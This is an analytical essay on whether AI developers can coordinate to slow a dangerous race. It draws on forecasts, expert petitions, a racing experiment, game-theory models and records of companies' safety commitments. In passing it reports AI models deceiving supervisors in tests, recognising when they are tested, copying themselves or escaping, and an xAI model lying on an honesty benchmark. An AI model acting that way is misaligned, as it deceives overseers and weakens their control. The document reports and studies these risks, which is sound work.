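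Other forecasters expect dramatic change much sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is very fast recursive self-improvement. It could in principle begin before AI can do every office job, because it requires AI to be good at AI research but not necessarily at law or accounting. So part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are about different events. The Institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to give the later dates less weight.

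Summaries of these forecasts can also mislead. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its own description of one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario fitted events best. This is weaker evidence than a direct prediction about AI.

Pacing has to start early enough to work, so a developer that expects the danger in 2027 has to decide almost at once, while one that expects it around 2050 can reasonably spend years on research first.

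### What experts have signed together

Joint statements show what people will say publicly alongside their rivals. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed a letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months later, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The company heads could sign it because it did not ask them to do anything specific.

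In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Developers normally carry on until experts agree that the danger is serious, but under this ban a lack of agreement would be enough to stop them. Again, the heads of the three companies did not sign.

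The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, covers research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance. They agreed, for instance, that researchers need better ways to test models that can tell when they are being tested, and to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. American and Chinese developers can agree on this fairly easily because sharing such research does little to weaken their competitive position. The contributors left policy aside, but they noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough if companies have no incentive to use them.

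In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio also published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Co-authors usually have to endorse an argument as well as its conclusion, so a joint paper can be better evidence of agreement than a signed statement.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the full text of the July 2026 petition by employees of AI companies. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers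 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these means as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

A copy of the list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Dario Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are poor measures of opinion, because somebody who did not sign may still agree or may never have seen the petition, but they are a reason not to treat the petition as the view of everyone who builds AI.

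Seventy signatories added public comments, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed with one another.

| Signatory | Company | View |
|---|---|---|
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Afraid of every future without a negotiated slowdown soon |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon urgently need a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban |
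| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should impose binding rules now |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but it could become so |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
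| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so any attempt needs careful planning |

Carroll and Moore both work for OpenAI and signed the same text, but they might well disagree if the company had to decide whether to stop training a model. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean doing more research on safety without slowing research at all. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted a clearer explanation of "pacing".

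O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He could be right despite the disagreement in the comments, because people can sincerely want the ability to slow down and still differ over when to use it.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advanced AI will most likely kill everyone. According to Mowshowitz, Soares complains that the phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous, because readers may take it to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories mean AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because it let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Axios reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI also helped shape the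 wording.

The compromise may have been worth making if the aim was to persuade Washington to prepare. The petition is much less useful to a company trying to predict whether its rivals would hold back, because someone who would race in almost any circumstances could also have signed it. Still, Schulman and Jeff Klingner of Google both valued it for letting people at different companies know that others share their worries. In a stag hunt, that knowledge can help even if it is not enough to produce a slowdown.

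### Scientists who doubt the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works or how to plan reliably, and that making it larger will not change this. He has compared regulating superhuman AI now to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. If he is right, slowing today's models would delay useful products without protecting people from dangerous systems, which nobody yet knows how to build.

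Language models have since done advanced mathematics and found serious security flaws in software, which makes it harder to argue that they are nowhere near expert ability. But mathematics and coding are unusually easy to train for, because computers can often check a proof or a program automatically. LeCun's doubts about how well these models understand the physical world are therefore still reasonable. Those doubts are less reassuring about loss of control, because the agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 did so without human-level intelligence. AI research also happens mostly on computers, so a system might speed it up without understanding much about physical objects.

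In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable, meaning that no evidence could prove them wrong. She has a point about the numbers, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could still have been correct even if humanity survives the next ten years. But researchers can test many of the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as whether models deceive their overseers or can copy themselves to other computers. A developer should probably give those tests more weight than anyone's overall percentage.

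Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of these steps. According to Scripps News, he thinks making a deadly virus takes far more than a design, because each stage must happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more capable AI system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's argument is a good reason to think that extinction by virus is harder than it sounds, but it does not apply to AI taking control gradually or to attacks on computer networks.

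### Accepting the risk but not the slowdown

Some people take the danger seriously but still oppose slowing down. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises one argument, that people learn to defend against misuse by working with capable AI, so a pause would leave them less prepared. This argument is stronger against stopping all research than against pacing, which could allow safety work on existing models to continue. It still has some force against pacing, because tests on today's models may not reveal how the next ones will behave.

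Several signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have related worries. Dawn Song of Meta writes that arbitrary limits could stifle innovation without measuring the real risk. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines fears that many proposals for a slowdown would give a small group control of AI. Developers also disagree about whether to publish models that anyone can download and modify. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign another open letter that summer, which defended such models. Even if one developer slowed its own work, others could keep building on models that are already public.

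Irving disagrees with them. According to Smartmania, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and could simply stop on their own.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That goes further than what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and a researcher who wants everyone to slow down may not want their own employer to do it alone.

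### What a developer could act on

A developer cannot decide whether to race from the survey figures alone. Under the rule in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a developer whose rival holds back should also hold back at a 25% risk of disaster if the disaster would be more than three times as bad as winning would be good. At a 1% risk, the disaster would have to be more than 99 times as bad. Both risk estimates fall within the middle half of researchers' answers. Someone who thinks the death of everyone on Earth is thousands of times worse than losing a market would hold back at either risk, so strong enough agreement about ethics could make the scientific disagreement matter much less.

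Surveys also usually cover the total risk from AI, not how much risk a developer's own speed adds. Saeri and colleagues came closest to measuring that added risk with their estimates for competitive dynamics, but those cover the whole industry and an unspecified set of precautions. There is no expert consensus on how much safer the world would be if a company delayed a model by three months.

Experts give developers much clearer guidance about testing. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% said developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% said developers should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey was small, and "sufficiently" leaves room for argument. Even so, a developer that finds its model helping to make biological weapons or escaping its overseers has strong expert support for stopping, whatever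 the overall chance of extinction. Respected experts disagree about whether a developer should slow down when its tests have found nothing alarming.

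## Whether knowing the danger slows competitors down

Even if researchers settled their disagreements and every developer knew exactly how much risk it was running, the developers would still be competing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how 338 paid volunteers behaved in roughly this position.

### A race with known odds

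Each volunteer played the role of a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

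Each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose everything it had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The winner's risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10% for one group of players, 60% for another and 90% for a third. In the 60% group, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

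Ignorance is unlikely to explain what the players did, because they had to pass a comprehension test before starting and could see both players' risks, positions and latest choices on the screen.

If each player had to pick one approach for the whole race, these would be the expected earnings in points:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
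| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the best choice whatever the rival does, and two players who choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival's choice. At 60%, a player needs to be about 68% sure that its rival will choose Safe before Safe is the better choice, but at 90% it needs to be only 3% sure. Safe should therefore have been a much easier choice for the 90% group than for the 60% group.

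From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no sign of this. In the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe that often and won had about an even chance of losing everything.

The higher rate in the 10% group may be a real response to the lower risk, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitudes to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

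Players' willingness to gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either. Before the race, each player showed this willingness by picking one of six bets, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

### Copying and catching up

The opponent's last move better predicted what a player would do. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often in later rounds.

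It is hard to tell how much of this was copying. Two players may both choose Unsafe round after round because both were reckless from the start. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allowed for lasting differences between pairs. In that analysis, the effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis, and it narrowly missed significance.

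The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048, against a threshold of 0.05) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that fear of falling behind drives reckless development, though it may well do so.

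Competitors who are behind may also react differently from one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor who overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk, while one who learns that it is far behind may give up and let the rival win, which lowers the risk. In the experiment, players who were behind had little reason to give up, because a single Unsafe move could make up half a step.

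### The models behind the experiment

Han, Pereira and colleagues had already modelled a race like this one in *To regulate or not* (2019). In the simplest version, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of losing everything.

Suppose the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way. Count the prize, spread over the time a careful developer needs to reach it, as 1. Two safe developers then get ½ each. An unsafe developer gets *s*(1 − *p*) against a safe one, which gets almost nothing, and two unsafe developers get half of *s*(1 − *p*) each. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones when

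*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But developers in the model do not choose as a group. They copy whoever is doing well, and safety spreads only if it pays against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires a higher risk:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, as in the experiment, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, taking the risk is best for everyone. Above 78%, developers act safely without being told to. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely. They think regulation is useful only in this zone, and harmful below it because it would slow worthwhile work.

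The 60% group falls inside the dilemma zone and the 90% group above it, so on this model the two groups should have behaved very differently. The experiment's rules don't exactly match the model's, but the lack of any difference between the groups is still evidence against the idea that a high enough risk makes competitors careful by itself.

In the model, safe developers also do better when the prize is far off, because income along the way then counts for more. So if experts agreed that advanced AI was both dangerous and close, their agreement that it was close would encourage developers to race.

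In this older model, adding developers who start safe and then copy their rival does not help, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and stays there. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that punishment can work better. A safe developer might report a reckless rival to the authorities or refuse to share knowledge with it, even if this slows both down. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers completely, safe development prevails throughout the dilemma zone.

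Fernández Domingos and Han built a new model to explain what their volunteers did, with four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move

A hundred simulated players use these strategies against one another. Now and then a player compares its earnings with another player's and may switch to that player's strategy. The probability of switching is

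1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*d*))

where *d* is how many more points the other player earned and β is how strongly players respond to earnings. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

With β at 2, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is below 20%. Conditionally Antisocial Safe dominates between 20% and 60%, though two players using this strategy never choose Safe against each other. Above 60%, Conditionally Safe dominates and players almost never make unsafe choices.

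The volunteers in the 90% group were still choosing Unsafe more than half the time, so this version does not describe them. The model fits best with β at 0.01, where a simulated player who meets somebody earning 50 points more copies them only 62% of the time. At that value, the model matches the data mainly because its players hardly respond to what they earn. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing how the volunteers behaved, so the fit shows only that copying is a possible explanation.

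The model is more useful for showing why unconditional safety fails. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an Always Safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, at a risk of only 10%. This raises the player's expected score from about 59 points to about 99. Likewise, a developer can gain an edge by skipping one round of testing, without abandoning safety altogether, and this is worthwhile if its rival never reacts.

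### From a £2 prize to a company

The volunteers earned a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and they could lose only a bonus they did not yet have. People may gamble more freely with a couple of pounds than with a company, though a much larger prize could also tempt them to take more risk. The volunteers were also anonymous, could not make promises, and faced one rival in a race that lasted minutes. A company has several rivals, and it also has a board, lawyers, and engineers who might resign.

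The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how often a company would choose speed over safety. It is better evidence against the idea that people who understand a serious risk to themselves will avoid it. The volunteers had clearer information about their risk than any AI developer has, and most of their choices were still unsafe.

The experiment differs from an AI catastrophe mainly in who gets hurt. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so losing was safe. In a nine-round race at 90%, a Conditionally Safe player facing an Always Unsafe one finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points for certain, while the winner can expect about 12. Losing a race to dangerous AI would offer no such protection. The runner-up would also gain less by being careful, because its rival could still cause the disaster. Sharing the risk would probably not be enough to change the result.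 Han and colleagues found that their three zones stay the same when competitors share the damage, and the developers in Gan's model race even though a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

Nobody outside the game could be harmed, so the experiment covers only scientific agreement and can't show whether the players would have held back to protect other people. A version in which an unsafe win took money from a bystander would better test ethical agreement.

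### When the warning comes from a rival

The volunteers could read the risk on a screen, but a real developer might first hear about a danger from a competitor and would have to decide whether to believe it.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two AI labs that each have a private early warning system for catastrophic risks. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that stops to work on safety may lose its place in the race, so its rival has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and even sincere warnings can look like manipulation. Outsiders have similar suspicions. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York politician accused tech companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public.

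Suppose, with invented figures, that lab A tells lab B that A's latest model deceived its supervisors in a test, and that B's next model will probably be dangerous too. B had put the chance that its next model would be dangerous at 10%. B thinks A's test would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. If B is sure that A is honest, it should now put the chance at 47%.

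But suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A would have sent the same warning whatever the test found. The warning is then much weaker evidence, and B's estimate rises only to 15%. B could run its own test, which would catch a real danger 70% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If that test also raises the alarm, B's estimate rises to 56%. If it doesn't, B's estimate falls to 6%, lower than before A's warning.

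A safety project would cost B 30 and, if the danger is real, save it from a loss of 100. If A keeps racing meanwhile, B loses another 60. B should therefore run the project if it is certain that A will run one too and thinks the probability of danger is above 30%. If B is certain that A won't, that probability has to be above 90%.

| What B has to go on | B's estimate of the danger | How sure B must be that A will act too |
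|---|---|---|
| A warning that may be a trick | 15% | B does not act |
| A warning B trusts | 47% | 72% |
| A warning that may be a trick, confirmed by B's own test | 56% | 57% |
| A warning B trusts, confirmed by B's own test | 86% | 6% |

The first result in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is a trap of this kind, in which labs set their thresholds for action too high because each fears losing its position, so even compelling warnings fail to produce a joint response. In the example, every estimate in the last three rows would justify a project by both labs, but a lab that expects to act alone would ignore all of them. Stronger evidence helps by reducing how much B needs to trust A, from a great deal when a warning is merely worrying to hardly at all when the estimate is 86%.

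Both problems arise because B would lose 60 points by stopping alone. That loss keeps B's threshold high and makes B suspicious of A, which could gain much of what B loses.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by sharing only what makes its warning sound most severe. Suppose A ran ten separate tests and showed B only the most alarming result. Even if there were no danger, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65%. If B knows that A picks its results in this way, the warning raises B's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to only about 15%, as small an increase as when the warning might have been a trick. A would be far more convincing if it published all ten results, because about eight tests should raise an alarm if the danger is real and about one if it isn't.

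According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. A developer with a long lead may therefore struggle to convince its rivals, because its evidence may come from a model that nobody else can build yet. Close competitors can check each other's claims more easily, but they have the most to lose by pausing. An embedded evaluator with access to both companies could help by repeating one company's test on the other's model, without either company having to reveal its work to the other.

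### Trusting a rival to act

A developer can know the risk and believe that its rival knows it too, yet still not trust the rival to act on it. The volunteers in the experiment knew the risk and had good reason to think their opponents did, since both players received the same instructions and saw the same screen, but they had no assurance about what the opponent would do next. Lab B knows less than the volunteers did, since it isn't sure that there is a danger or that Lab A believes its own warning.

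A visible accident could convince competitors both that the danger is real and that their rivals believe it too, since none would have to take another's word for it. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a "warning shot" would change little unless it led to liability rules or other changes in what competitors stand to gain. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's might even speed up, because the accident would have shown how bad it would be for the rival to finish first.

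Trust depends more on what competitors can see each other doing. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, and want future experiments to test whether these can stop one player's unsafe choice from spreading to the other. A rival's hidden progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would make such trust harder to justify. Openness can also reduce the need for trust. Gan finds that developers slow to the common pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. No leading company is likely to volunteer for that, but sharing some findings might still reduce the disadvantage of waiting for a rival.

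## Whether developers kept safety promises that became costly

A published promise can be a harder test of agreement than a survey, a petition or a game played for £2, because outsiders can compare what a company said it would do with what it did. The test is harder when the company has to give up more to keep its promise. A company gives up nothing by publishing a report it would have written anyway, but it may fall behind its competitors if it stops training a model.

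Companies that weaken a promise usually say either that their rivals would not have followed the same rule or that they have learned something that made the rule a poor one. New knowledge should lead companies to tighten some rules as well as loosen others, and a company that drops a rule for this reason can often replace it with something better. Competition mostly leads companies to loosen rules, and the temptation is greatest when a rule is about to become burdensome. These signs are only a rough guide to why a company weakened a promise, because both explanations can be true of the same decision.

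### OpenAI's offer to help a safer rival

Perhaps the most demanding promise by any leading developer is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly the same as advanced AI) would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary, but OpenAI expected to do this once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

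To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to give up almost everything it hopes to gain from winning. It was a non-profit with little to sell in 2018, but by 2026 it was seeking a trillion-dollar valuation.

Nobody can prove that OpenAI has broken the promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival has good values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to building AGI. Anthropic had the leading public model in November 2026, but OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

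In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention its charter's promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on the company's website afterwards, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. Sam Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing it widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this might not want the two leading developers to join forces. But OpenAI already warned against concentrating power in the charter, and the race it feared then has since begun. Competition is the simpler explanation for the omission, since OpenAI now has far more to lose by helping a rival.

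### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included searching their models for dangerous behaviour before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The companies would have to pay for staff and security, but they did not promise to slow down.

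Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. So the companies closest to the frontier generally did better than the rest.

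The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. Strong security is expensive, but the low scores are poor evidence that companies skipped this promise, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories also hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

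Wang and colleagues also cannot tell whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. The commitments were often vague and had no system for checking them, a gap that the White House Accord of 2026 partly fills with outside auditors. The scores therefore measure how much companies documented, and a high score is only modest evidence that a promise to the government restrained a company.

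### Seoul, and safety reports that came late

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning its rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits it had set. Keeping this second promise could be very costly, although each company could choose its own limits.

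Most of the leading companies published a safety framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a count of 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no framework from four of the nine developers it grades by June 2026. Mistral of France and Z.ai of China had signed the commitments in Seoul and were about 16 months late, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed.

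Elon Musk's xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft that was largely placeholders, and published a fuller version six months later. Its clearest rule was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks company safety policies. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding, but Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves.

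New knowledge is unlikely to explain an exception made after a week, but competition or carelessness might. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. Outsiders can catch a breach of a numerical rule, but a company can also tune a model until it barely passes.

Google's case is harder to judge. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety tests and that Deep Think had passed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, with separate safety documentation.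 Gallagher infers that users had been using this new model for seven days while Google cited the old model's evaluation. That seems likely but not certain, and Google may well have done the tests without publishing them.

Outside safety testing can protect customers but still finish too late to reveal that a model might escape or sabotage work inside the company before its release. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's statement that outside testing of its model finished only after "some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

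### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Either rule could delay a valuable product, and the second could slow research. A Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

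The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

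The reasoning is fairly strong for misuse, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from another company's model. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's escaped system does not make a second escaped system harmless. The third condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other's safeguards. Both could still drop to just above the standard of the most careless developer in the market, much as Polborn's models of competition predict.

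OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on particular risks, with stronger requirements. New knowledge plausibly explains some of the other changes. For instance, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category because sudden acceleration could cause harms that are hard to predict. It made nuclear weapons a topic for further research, partly because building them takes fissile material as well as information. A critic's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and better on risks inside the company, but not much of a commitment, because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The clause about careless rivals is openly a response to competition and does not rest on any discovery about AI.

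In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful goals, whenever a model is High in any main category. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report for Codex that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. According to Gallagher, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the rule was meant only for models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

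Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. They have the better case, since the sentence sets High capability as its only condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the sentence appears in a list of "potential" responses to long-range autonomy. But if OpenAI could not measure autonomy reliably, the cautious course was to assume that Codex might have it.

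By August 2026 OpenAI had a model, Astra, that might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. The framework had said that OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did act on its promise of safeguards during development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also paused some training. On the available evidence, OpenAI was late in updating its rules but kept the more important part of the promise, and lost some time by doing so.

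It is disputed whether OpenAI still had the right people to apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 came closest to a plain promise to stop. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.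 Keeping that commitment could have meant pausing for months while rivals moved ahead.

Anthropic kept the promise the first time it applied. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. They include automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says that it was often unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, that it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and that the costs were "reasonable". This showed that Anthropic would accept moderate costs for safety when in doubt, but it did not test the promise to pause.

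The promise also affected other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies built filters of the same kind. This supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, at least for precautions that a company can take without falling behind.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the earlier changes below in its changelog and the last one in its introduction.

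| Date | What Anthropic relaxed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| October 2024 | Signs that a model can survive and copy itself lead to more tests, and no longer to stricter safeguards automatically | The abilities first chosen as a trigger did not justify ASL-3 |
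| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the larger danger |
| February 2026 | A pause depends on what competitors do | If careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace |

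New knowledge explains the first three changes fairly well. Anthropic also tightened the policy in the same period, adding a threshold in October 2024 for models that speed up AI research and another in March 2025 for models that could help a state's weapons programme.
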